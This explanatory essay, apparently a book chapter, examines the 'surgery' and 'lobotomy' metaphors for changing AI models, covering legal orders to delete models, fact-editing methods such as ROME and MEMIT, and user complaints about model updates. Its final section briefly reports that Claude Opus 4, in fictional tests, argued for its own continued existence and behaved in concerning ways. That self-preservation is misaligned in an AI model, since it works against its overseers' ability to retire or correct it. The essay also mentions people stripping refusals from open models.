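Machine learning researchers often read Article 17 as covering trained models as well as training data. Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still disputed, and that the article probably doesn't extend to deleting an entire model at one person's request. Data from thousands or millions of other people shaped the same weights, and many people may depend on the model.

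If an authority finds that a model was trained unlawfully, the EDPB says it can impose a fine, temporarily limit the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. Where partial erasure isn't possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, if that is proportionate. It can consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

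The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has already made companies delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which had misled users of its photo app about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. In 2022 the FTC and the Justice Department reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images of shoppers, along with any models built from them, after its facial recognition system wrongly flagged people as likely shoplifters.

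These orders rest on a different metaphor, that of ill-gotten gains. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". A thief has to give up what he bought with stolen money even though he has spent the money. By the same reasoning, a company has to give up a model trained on deceptively obtained photos, whether or not the weights still hold anyone's face. The FTC needed to show how the company had obtained the data, which is far easier to prove than what training left in the weights.

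The remedy suits a narrow model built on wrongly obtained data. It is much harder to justify for a general language model in which the offending data is a tiny part of its training data. It would also do little for Ms Müller, whose complaint is about one answer. A developer also cannot delete the copies of a published model that other people have downloaded.

### The European amendments

EU legislators are now deciding how freely developers may use personal data in the first place. The European Commission has proposed a GDPR article that would let developers rely on "legitimate interest". This existing legal basis allows an organisation to use data without consent if it needs the data for a lawful and specific purpose and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. Many developers already rely on it. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne accepted Meta's reliance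 on it and refused a consumer group's request to stop the company from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

In April 2026 the member states firmly opposed the new article, and Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October they agreed a negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), that restored it as Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the article would expressly allow developers to process personal data on this basis, without consent, when they develop or operate an AI model.

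noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation" and says it would make processing for AI automatically lawful. That claim goes too far if authorities still have to weigh the interests on both sides, as the existing legal basis requires. But noyb has a point about the safeguards the Council added. They refer to the right to object and the duty to organise compliance, both of which would apply anyway.

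The change would affect erasure because unlawful processing is one of the grounds for it under Article 17. If the law permitted more training, people could use that ground less often. They could still object to the processing and demand erasure unless the developer had overriding reasons to continue.

None of this is law yet. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported in early October that the European Parliament was still deeply divided, and KIberblick expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council also wants to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. If the Council succeeds, authorities and courts will still have to decide for each model whether its weights contain personal data.

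## Brain surgery: changing single facts in the weights

Mia Müller, the imaginary nurse whom a clinic's chatbot accused of stealing medicines, might ask the developer only to correct the model's false answer, rather than delete a dataset or the whole model. In model editing, researchers change a few weights directly so that the model gives a new answer about a particular fact. They also call this surgery, which implies that the fact has a place in the weights, that somebody can find that place, and that cutting there leaves the rest of the model intact.

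### Brain damage and the brain surgeon

The surgical words go back at least to 1990, when engineers used them for making networks smaller. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, deleted weights from a network that read handwritten digits, by setting them to zero and keeping them there. The obvious choice is to delete the smallest weights, but a small weight can matter a lot. They instead estimated the harm from deleting a weight *u* as

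½ × *h* × *u*²

where *h* measures how sharply the error curves upward as that weight moves away from its trained value. After some retraining, the network performed almost as well with 60 percent of its weights gone. Le Cun and colleagues also found that they could "excise" a whole layer of an earlier network, which then misread slightly fewer digits.

The estimate assumed that the harm from deleting two weights equals the sum of the harm from deleting each one alone. This worked for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30 percent of the weights. After that, the actual error diverged from the prediction, partly because the weights interact.

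Hassibi and Stork (1993) dropped the assumption in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* because they found strong interactions between weights in every problem they examined. Suppose two weights do partly the same job. Each has *h* = 1, and their interaction is 0.8, so raising one largely makes up for lowering the other. Deleting a weight of 1 and leaving the other alone adds 0.5 to the error. Also raising the other weight by 0.8 reduces the increase to 0.18. Hassibi and Stork's method calculates such adjustments for all the remaining weights, which is why they named it Optimal Brain Surgeon. In one network with nine weights, the older method deleted a weight whose loss retraining could not make up for.

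The original surgeon metaphor included the idea that a cut affects the rest of the brain. Researchers lost that idea when they began editing individual facts in a model's weights.

### Neurons for facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. A "neuron" here is one of the 36,864 intermediate numbers that BERT's layers compute for each token. To find the neurons behind "The capital of Ireland is Dublin", they raised each neuron in small steps from zero to its normal value and added up how much the steps changed the probability of "Dublin". They did this for several wordings of the fact and kept the neurons that scored highly in most of them. This left about four neurons per fact on average.

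Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent. Dai and colleagues then performed what they called "knowledge surgery". They changed the weights attached to about four neurons, subtracting the numbers that represent the old answer and adding those for a new one. The new answer became the model's top answer in 34.4 percent of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. They fairly presented this as a proof of concept, since the neurons are plainly involved in producing the facts but about two in three edits failed.

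Researchers have since used the word "surgery" for changing a model's behavior as well as its facts. In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) edit a small subset of weights to make a model less abusive. They report up to 90 percent less toxic output on one test and 49 percent less on another.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the best-known method for editing facts. ROME relies on how a language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called its internal activity. An attention block adds information from earlier tokens to this list, and a feed-forward block adds the result of processing each token on its own.

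To locate a fact, Meng and colleagues run the model three times:

1. They enter "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all the internal activity. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. They enter the same text but add random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle". The model usually loses the answer.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded activity at one token in one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activity carried information about the answer.

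They repeat the third run for every token and layer and call the procedure causal tracing. Across 1,000 facts in the model GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came through the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers.

Meng and colleagues treat part of such a block as a lookup table. The key is the pattern of numbers that the block computes when it reaches the end of "Space Needle", and the value is what the block then adds to the token's activity. The weights turn one into the other by multiplication. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key and a new value. It gets the key by averaging the pattern over a set of random text snippets that end in the name. It finds the value by searching for numbers that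 would make "Paris" the likely answer without much changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". Then it changes the weights once:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

- W is the grid of weights that turns keys into values, and W′ is the same grid after the edit.
- k* is the key for the Space Needle, written as a column of numbers.
- Wk* is the value that the table gives for this key now, and v* is the value it should give. The difference v* − Wk* is the correction.
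- C is a grid that records how keys overlap in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns a column into a row. A column times a row gives a whole grid, while a row times a column gives a single number.

If the key k* goes into the edited table, the fraction cancels and v* comes out exactly. Any other key k receives a share of the same correction:

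share = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

If keys have only two numbers, C is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and k* = (1, 0), then the share of the change another key receives is its first number. A key of (0, 1) has no overlap with k* and receives none of the change. A key of (0.6, 0.8) receives 60 percent of it. If that key belongs to another Seattle landmark, the edit also pushes that landmark more than halfway towards Paris.

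C is meant to limit this. Suppose the key (0.6, 0.8) is very common in ordinary text, so that C has 4.24 and 6.76 on its diagonal and 4.32 in the other two places. The share for (0.6, 0.8) drops from 60 percent to 9 percent, but the damage moves to the key (0, 1). Its share was zero in the first version and is now −64 percent, a large change in the opposite direction. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which makes such conflicts easier to avoid, but a model also has far more than three facts to protect. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that correlations of this kind between internal representations are the main source of unwanted side effects.

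ROME did well in its first tests of single edits. On 7,500 deliberately false facts, it nearly always made the new answer more likely than the old one, and it did so in 96 percent of rephrased questions. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more likely than the false one 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before any editing and only 40 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. In one example, the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

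The vaccine was not part of the edit. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model guesses plausible new claims that have no basis, and they offer ROME as a tool for studying models, not as a practical way to update them.

### Whether a fact has a place

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence that causal tracing had located facts correctly, because edits worked best, on average, in the middle layers it had identified. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this for individual facts, tracing 652 of them in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Many seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor usually make edits. If the surgery metaphor is right, an edit should work best in the layer where tracing finds the fact.

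Knowing where a fact had been traced barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between a fact's traced presence and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the fact's traced location raised that to 94.8 percent. On a scale where 1 means that the new answer has become certain, edits averaged above 0.96 at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and using other editing methods, but location never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variation.

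Hase and colleagues' tentative explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit in one layer doesn't show that the fact came from there. They still consider causal tracing informative about where information travels while the model runs, but that turns out to be a poor guide to where someone should intervene. Their models are small by current standards, and the facts were short and simple.

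A later experiment found the same gap for "truthfulness". Researchers had located it in a few attention heads, the units that make up an attention block, partly because changing those heads made a model's answers more truthful. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) searched for the best change at the chosen heads and then at 16 heads picked at random. The random heads often worked just as well. Some researchers now skip localization. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgments, applies ROME at the software's default layer without tracing.

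In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) go further and doubt that the neurons hold knowledge at all. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar and found one neuron in BERT for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Silencing the plural neuron made "several" and "both" less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which isn't a plural word but usually comes before plural nouns. Silencing the neurons changed at most about 5 percent of the model's choices between right and wrong forms. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons hold patterns of word use, and they hope for an account free of "misbegotten metaphors about knowledge and human reasoning".

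The grammar result alone doesn't prove much, because the same weights could store both grammar and facts. A stronger objection to the word "knowledge" is how little follows from an edit. When Niu and colleagues used ROME to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

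The edit itself does have a location, and it is easier to find than the original fact was. ROME's edit is "rank one", meaning that every row of the grid it adds to W is a multiple of the same row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify the edited layer.

### What ought to change with the fact

A surgeon who removes an appendix wants every other organ to stay as it was, but someone editing a fact in a model should want related facts to change with it. If the footballer Lionel Messi joins a team in another country, his league and country of residence change too, so updating only his team makes the model inconsistent. The third inference, that an edit should leave everything else unchanged, is therefore wrong as a goal, whether or not editors achieve it.

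Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test of these knock-on facts. One edit gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Afterwards the model should name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, include Carminowe when asked for the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson", keep Tyka Nelson as a sibling and still name the same mother for Prince. It should also combine the new fact with others, for example to give the profession of Prince's sibling. The test was lenient because it counted only edits that had worked and related facts that the model had known beforehand.

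ROME and two other methods had average scores between 38 and 66 percent, depending on the model and the set of facts. They handled other names for the same person well but did much worse on logical consequences, especially for famous subjects, which have more facts attached. On GPT-J, ROME got 54 percent of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and under 6 percent for famous ones. When ROME failed, the model kept its old answer only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise it avoided answering or produced something wrong.

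The best method in the comparison left the weights unchanged. Cohen and colleagues began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This beat ROME by more than 10 points on one model and by 29 on another. A correction in the prompt would probably help Ms Müller more than an edit to the weights, but only in systems that include the correction.

### A thousand operations

A developer that corrects one fact will soon have to correct others, which ROME handles badly. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested ROME and a new method, MEMIT, by adding 10,000 facts to GPT-J. ROME added them one at a time, and 21 percent were in place at the end. MEMIT, which calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers, reached 96.7 percent.

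MEMIT loses this advantage when the edits arrive one after another, as real corrections do. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that the model first slowly loses earlier edits and some of its other abilities, then collapses, in MEMIT's case after about 1,400 edits. Well before that point, GPT-2 XL could no longer tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. The overlap example explains the gradual loss, because each edit also shifts the values of other keys, including those of earlier edits.

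A single edit with ROME could disable a model, partly because the software computed the keys inconsistently. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that a corrected version preserved the model's general performance over long series of edits, though the edits themselves worked slightly less often.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, suspected that the standard tests overstated the success of every editing method. Those tests ask the question in the exact words used for the edit, feed the model the correct preceding tokens instead of its own as it answers, and cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. One edited model had to name the first woman nominated to India's upper house, for which the expected answer was "Mary Kom". When allowed to finish, it wrote that Mary Kom was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. The standard test would check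 only the first two words and mark the answer correct. On Llama 3 8B, removing the cut-off alone lowered ROME's measured success from 95 percent to 48 percent.

Yang and colleagues collected questions that models had got wrong, edited in the right answers and let the models reply normally. Average success in a first trial was 38.5 percent, where earlier work had reported about 96. They then made 1,000 edits in a row. These are their results for Llama 3 8B, using the corrected version of ROME:

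| Method | One edit, old test | One edit, realistic test | After 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated knowledge preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100.0% |

WISE and GRACE leave the original weights unchanged and store new facts in an added component. GRACE is the only method in the table that preserves the rest of the model's behavior, but the edited model hardly ever produces the new fact. Plain fine-tuning, which is not usually called surgery, did better than ROME and MEMIT after 1,000 edits.

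Smit's comparison of a model to an engine suggested that a mechanic could replace a faulty part without changing the rest. This is roughly true of a single edit to a small model, leaving aside other facts that follow from the edited one, but it is false of a thousand edits made with the methods of 2022 to 2024.

### The methods of 2026

Some researchers have responded to these results by trying to keep each edit from affecting what the model already has. In the two-number example, the program could build the change from the row (0.8, −0.6) instead of C. The key (1, 0) would still get the whole correction, and (0.6, 0.8) would get none. Mathematicians call the set of directions that have no effect on the protected keys a null space. *LOKI* (2026) develops a null-space method that handles long series of edits without added memory. The space is limited, though. In the example, (0, 1) now receives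 −75 percent of the correction, and with only two numbers per key, no row can correct (1, 0) and spare both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1).

Making several edits to the same subject is particularly hard. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes RoSE, which scored 67.3 percent on Llama 3.1 8B after 20 successive edits and 59.2 percent after 40. It did better on another model, but a product with millions of users could need many more than 40 corrections.

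Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, attribute much of the trouble to overfitting, where the edit fits the exact prompt used to make it and little else. Their method repeats earlier edits as it goes and trains the model on which kinds of answer to prefer. They report large gains in how well edited facts carry over to other questions.

The strongest mathematical result is the most recent. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) compares leading methods over 10,000 successive edits and finds that they do worse when the edits are made one at a time than in a single batch. It then gives a method that produces, after every edit, the same weights as making all the edits so far together. This method can't do better than a batch, and in Yang and colleagues' realistic test even the best batch setting left fewer than 30 percent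 of 1,000 edits working. How much it helps in practice depends on how well its batch solution does under that kind of test.

Other researchers correct a model's answers without editing its weights. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) argue that weight edits become unstable when many are made in sequence. Their system, LightEdit, looks up the corrected fact, adds it to the question and lowers the probability of the model's original answer while the model is writing. They report better results than existing editors on three tests. In unlearning terms, LightEdit's approach is suppression, because the old fact remains in the model.

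### What would count as finding a fact

Suppose a researcher tells Ms Müller that the false accusation is in layer 12. An edit there that works is weak evidence, because an edit in layer 5 might have worked too. Hase and colleagues recommend stating exactly what question a search is meant to answer before using an edit to confirm it. For a claim that would justify the word "surgery", four results together would be convincing:

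1. Edits in layer 12 work clearly better than equally careful edits in other layers, including layers picked at random.
2. The search also gets other facts right. If it places a different fact in layer 20, edits to that fact work best in layer 20.
3. Disabling the part that the search identified removes the accusation in every wording, including the reverse question of which nurse lost her licence for theft. Further training on unrelated facts doesn't bring it back, as it often did after unlearning.
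4. Unrelated knowledge survives, in a test that lets the model finish its answers.

Causal tracing failed the second test in GPT-J, and the heads for truthfulness failed the first. The neurons that Dai and colleagues found did beat random ones, but silencing them only made the right answer less likely.

Niu and colleagues think the search has been too narrow. They want researchers to trace whole circuits, the chains of attention and feed-forward blocks that together produce an answer, though in 2024 they judged the available methods ad hoc and tested on only a few tasks. A fact with a circuit would have a location in the way that a bus route does, which can be traced on a map but shares streets with other routes. A developer who disabled part of the circuit for Ms Müller's sake would have to check what else had stopped working.

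## Lobotomy: what safety training and model updates take away

Surgeons who performed lobotomies cut most of the connections between the front of the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain, hoping to relieve severe mental illness. The Portuguese neurologist António Egas Moniz directed the first operations in 1935 and received a share of the 1949 Nobel Prize in medicine for the treatment. By 1951, American surgeons had performed almost 20,000. Lobotomies couldn't be undone, whereas a developer who edits a model can compare it with the unedited version and restore the old weights if the edit breaks something else.

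In a survey of British patients lobotomised between 1942 and 1954, 41 percent had recovered fully or significantly, a quarter had not changed, and 4 percent had died of the operation. But many survivors became passive and emotionally flat, and doctors recognised that lobotomy relieved symptoms but damaged personality and intellect. Walter Freeman, who promoted it in the United States, hoped to make patients more amenable to social pressures. He described one 29-year-old woman as a "smiling, lazy, and satisfactory patient with the personality of an oyster". Doctors began to abandon lobotomy in the 1950s, and it is now a notorious example of medical cruelty.

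A user who says that a company has lobotomised a chatbot is making a serious accusation. The word implies that the damage is permanent, that the model's personality has gone flat, and that someone deliberately harmed a victim to make them easier to manage.

### Bing in February 2023

Early in 2023 Microsoft let testers try a chatbot, codenamed Sydney, in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot soon made the news for trying to break up a journalist's marriage. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is a question and a reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* says that very long sessions can confuse the underlying model, and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

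Tangermann, in *Microsoft Has "Lobotomized" Its Rebellious Bing AI*, quotes a Reddit user who wrote that "of course MS lobotomized her" after the bad press. The user casts Microsoft as the culprit and the chatbot as the victim. A limit on turns is only a counter in the software around the model, and it can't explain the shorter answers and constant refusals to continue that testers also complained of. Microsoft might have rewritten the chatbot's instructions, added a filter or fine-tuned the model, but the testers couldn't find out which.

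Microsoft soon raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Windows Central also reported a later increase to 10 and 120.

### Four changes that look alike

A chatbot can become duller overnight for at least four reasons, and users call all of them lobotomy. (A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's text.)

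| Event | What the company does | The model's weights | How the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further, for example to refuse dangerous requests | Change | Return to a saved copy of the earlier weights |
| New system prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions | Stay the same | Restore the old text |
| Output filter | Adds software that blocks some answers | Stay the same | Switch the filter off |
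| Replacement | Sends users' messages to another model | Stay the same, in the old model | Send them to the old model again |

Only fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and even then the developer can work on a copy. Unlike a surgeon, who had only one brain to operate on, a developer who keeps the earlier file has both the original model and the altered one.

When a company replaces a model, users can easily think it has altered the old one, because the product usually keeps its name. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, complains that Claude began to misread harmless questions as sinister after Anthropic released new models, and writes that this isn't the Claude of old. This is literally true, because the new models have different weights. In 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*, a user of the companion app Character.AI uses the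 word "lobotomized" for a new model that tends to narrate action instead of joining in the dialogue. The company had replaced several older models with this one and had also added filters, so some users probably experienced two of the four events at once.

People also use "lobotomy" for changes they only suspect. Rajbhar, in a blog post about early 2026, describes "stealth updates" that supposedly lobotomised new models three or four weeks after launch. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions the more ordinary possibility that users get used to a model that first seemed magical and start noticing its flaws. Either explanation would lead to the same complaints at about the same time, so we can't tell from complaints alone which is correct.

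### The complaints about Claude Code

In spring 2026, many programmers said that Anthropic had "nerfed" (a gamers' word for weakened) its coding tool, Claude Code. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the chip company AMD's AI group, analysed 6,852 session files and argued that the model had been reasoning less and giving up sooner since February. VentureBeat describes her analysis and a much weaker piece of evidence, a viral post reporting that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 percent on a test of accuracy. The first run used six tasks and the second used 30, and on the six tasks common to both, the score dropped by about two points.

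Anthropic eventually found three causes, which it sets out in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

- On 4 March it lowered the default effort setting, so the model reasoned for less time before answering. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released software that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for an hour. A bug made the software clear it again at every later turn, until the fix on 10 April.
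- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and the text between steps to 25. In later tests, one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

None of these three changes altered the weights. The bug is the most interesting because it produced what looked like brain damage. Claude became repetitive and seemed to have lost the reasons for its earlier choices, because the software was deleting its reasoning from the prompt.

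Users were partly right to blame Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Two of the three changes were deliberate, and the lower effort setting did trade quality for speed. The stronger accusation, that Anthropic was secretly weakening the model to save computing power, is unproven, and the company denies it. But the three changes don't explain how the decline Laurenzo described began, because it started in February, before any of them. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, attributed part of what users were seeing to another default that changed on 9 February.

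Faults of this kind have happened before. When GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" for part of a day in August 2025, OpenAI blamed a fault in the software that chooses which model answers, in an update that Willison (2025) reproduces. Later that month, a faulty update to the software that runs Claude Opus 4.1 made some of its answers worse for 56.5 hours. In a post on that fault, Willison (2025) notes that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, and that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Outsiders have to take the company's word for this, whereas they could compare the files of a model that anyone can download.

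### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, first when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* describes this withdrawal as the biggest source of complaints about the launch. OpenAI quickly restored the model for paying users. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would withdraw GPT-4o again on 13 February.

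This time the protesters talked about death more than surgery. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving': OpenAI has switched off ChatGPT-4o* quotes users who described AI friends as "erased". Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, recounts that a petition drew more than 21,000 signatures and that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported plans for protests at OpenAI's headquarters. The campaign's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) calls the withdrawal the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset", which describes the model as both a victim and property.

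GPT-4o's weights were the same on 14 February as on 12 February, but ordinary users had lost access to the model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the retired models would remain available through the API, the service that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. According to Small, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT is so widely used that this could easily be several hundred thousand people.

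### What safety training costs

Fine-tuning is the only event on the list that could damage a model's weights, so the damage claim has to be tested there. Researchers call the loss of ability that comes with safety training a "safety tax" or "alignment tax". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause. This definition assumes the loss, but only measurements can show whether a given model has lost any ability.

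The survey does describe real losses. Lin and colleagues found that training models to give answers people prefer made them worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps, on two sets of safety data. The model lost more of its general ability as it became safer.

Later work suggests that much depends on the method. The researchers behind *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) trained reasoning models to refuse harmful questions, then tested them on mathematics, science and programming. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction:

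W′ = W + BA

If W is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it has nearly 16.8 million of them. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the training program adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. The paper reports that LoRA avoids the safety tax. LoRA is also about as reversible as a change to a model can be, because removing BA restores the original model.

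The most recent figures come from *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), which measures four small models before and after a new kind of safety fine-tuning. One of its five tests, TruthfulQA, checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The others cover school science, academic subjects and common sense. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Model | TruthfulQA | Average of the other four tests | Largest drop on any test |
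|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +9.1 | −1.4 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | +14.3 | +0.3 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +13.8 | −0.9 | −3.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +11.8 | −0.3 | −1.2 |

Excluding TruthfulQA, 10 of the 16 scores fell, 5 rose and 1 stayed the same, with an average loss of about half a point. "Lobotomy" is a poor description of a loss that small. But at least three of the models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the table shows the effect of one more round of training, not of safety training as a whole. A model can also keep its school science scores while becoming much worse to talk to, and none of these tests measures what went wrong for the Character.AI user who wanted dialogue and got narration.

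Some safety training leaves no earlier version of the model to compare with. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic texts to a model's original training data to make it better behaved from the start, and reports a marginal effect on general abilities. This method doesn't remove anything from an existing model, though a critic could still say that the model would have been livelier without those texts.

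### Whether the abilities are still there

A lower score after fine-tuning can mean that the model has lost an ability or become less likely to use it. Fine-tuning can destroy abilities, as catastrophic forgetting shows. But since unlearning methods often leave in place the knowledge they are meant to remove, it would be surprising if training a model to be polite or cautious regularly destroyed its ability to translate.

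Lin and colleagues' results fit this, though they don't prove it. The survey reports that model merging worked best of the remedies they tried. Merging here means averaging the weights from before and after the safety training, so a weight that went from 0.2 to 0.6 would end up at 0.4. The merged model recovers some of the lost ability while keeping some of the training. But merging brings the old weights back in, so it can't show what the fine-tuned weights held on their own.

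The retraining tests from unlearning research would give better evidence. If a little further training on other subjects restored the model's ability to translate, the model had never lost it. If the model had to relearn translation from scratch, the critics' term "lobotomy" would be closer to accurate for that skill.

(Confusingly, people also use "lobotomy" for stripping the refusals out of open models, which is roughly the reverse of safety training.)

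### Is there a patient?

The word "lobotomy" makes sense only if there is a patient whom the operation can harm, and people disagree about whether a language model is one.

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in acting on the possibility that models' welfare matters. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models when it retires them. It gave several reasons, including that users value particular models and that researchers may want to study them. Another reason is safety. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence, and when it had no other option, it behaved in ways that Anthropic found concerning. Only the last reason, which Anthropic labels the most speculative, concerns the welfare of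 the models themselves, which might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

That last reason supports a precautionary argument. Nobody knows whether a model can be harmed, deleting its weights can't be undone, and keeping a file is cheap, so a company should keep the file. The argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't require anyone to believe that models are conscious, but it doesn't justify much more than keeping the file. Keeping every old model running would be expensive, since Anthropic says the cost grows roughly in line with the number of models. The argument also gives developers no reason to avoid fine-tuning, provided they save the earlier weights.

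In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls these "excellent first steps" and wants Anthropic to find ways to keep old models accessible. Anthropic has since done so for one, Claude Opus 3, which retired in January 2026 but is still available to paying users. Anthropic also gave it a newsletter after its interview answers included a wish to keep sharing its "musings". The Decoder reports that critics find it increasingly hard to tell this kind of philosophical caution from marketing.

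The interviews are weak evidence. Claude Opus 3's answers included the phrase "at peace with my own retirement", but the model was trained on human writing, which includes many farewells, and its developer also fine-tuned how it writes about itself. Training could therefore produce a serene answer whatever the model experiences, if it experiences anything. A protest would be just as hard to interpret. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic concedes that the context of an interview can bias the answers, and says it remains uncertain about the moral status of its models.

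Even someone who thinks models may have interests has to say what the operation harmed. If the patient is the set of weights, then Bing's turn limits, the Claude Code system prompt and the retirement of GPT-4o left it unchanged. If the patient is the character in a conversation, a new system prompt might change it as much as fine-tuning does, and a user might end it by closing the chat. The word "lobotomy" hides this choice because a human patient has one brain and one personality, so there is no need to specify which is the patient.

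Calling later training a "lobotomy" also implies that the model had a healthy personality beforehand. But the manner that people miss in an old chatbot came largely from fine-tuning too. Anyone who calls a later round of training mutilation needs to explain why the earlier round was not. They might answer that the earlier round was more like an upbringing. That is a reasonable description of what happens to a child, but applying it to a model assumes there is someone to bring up.

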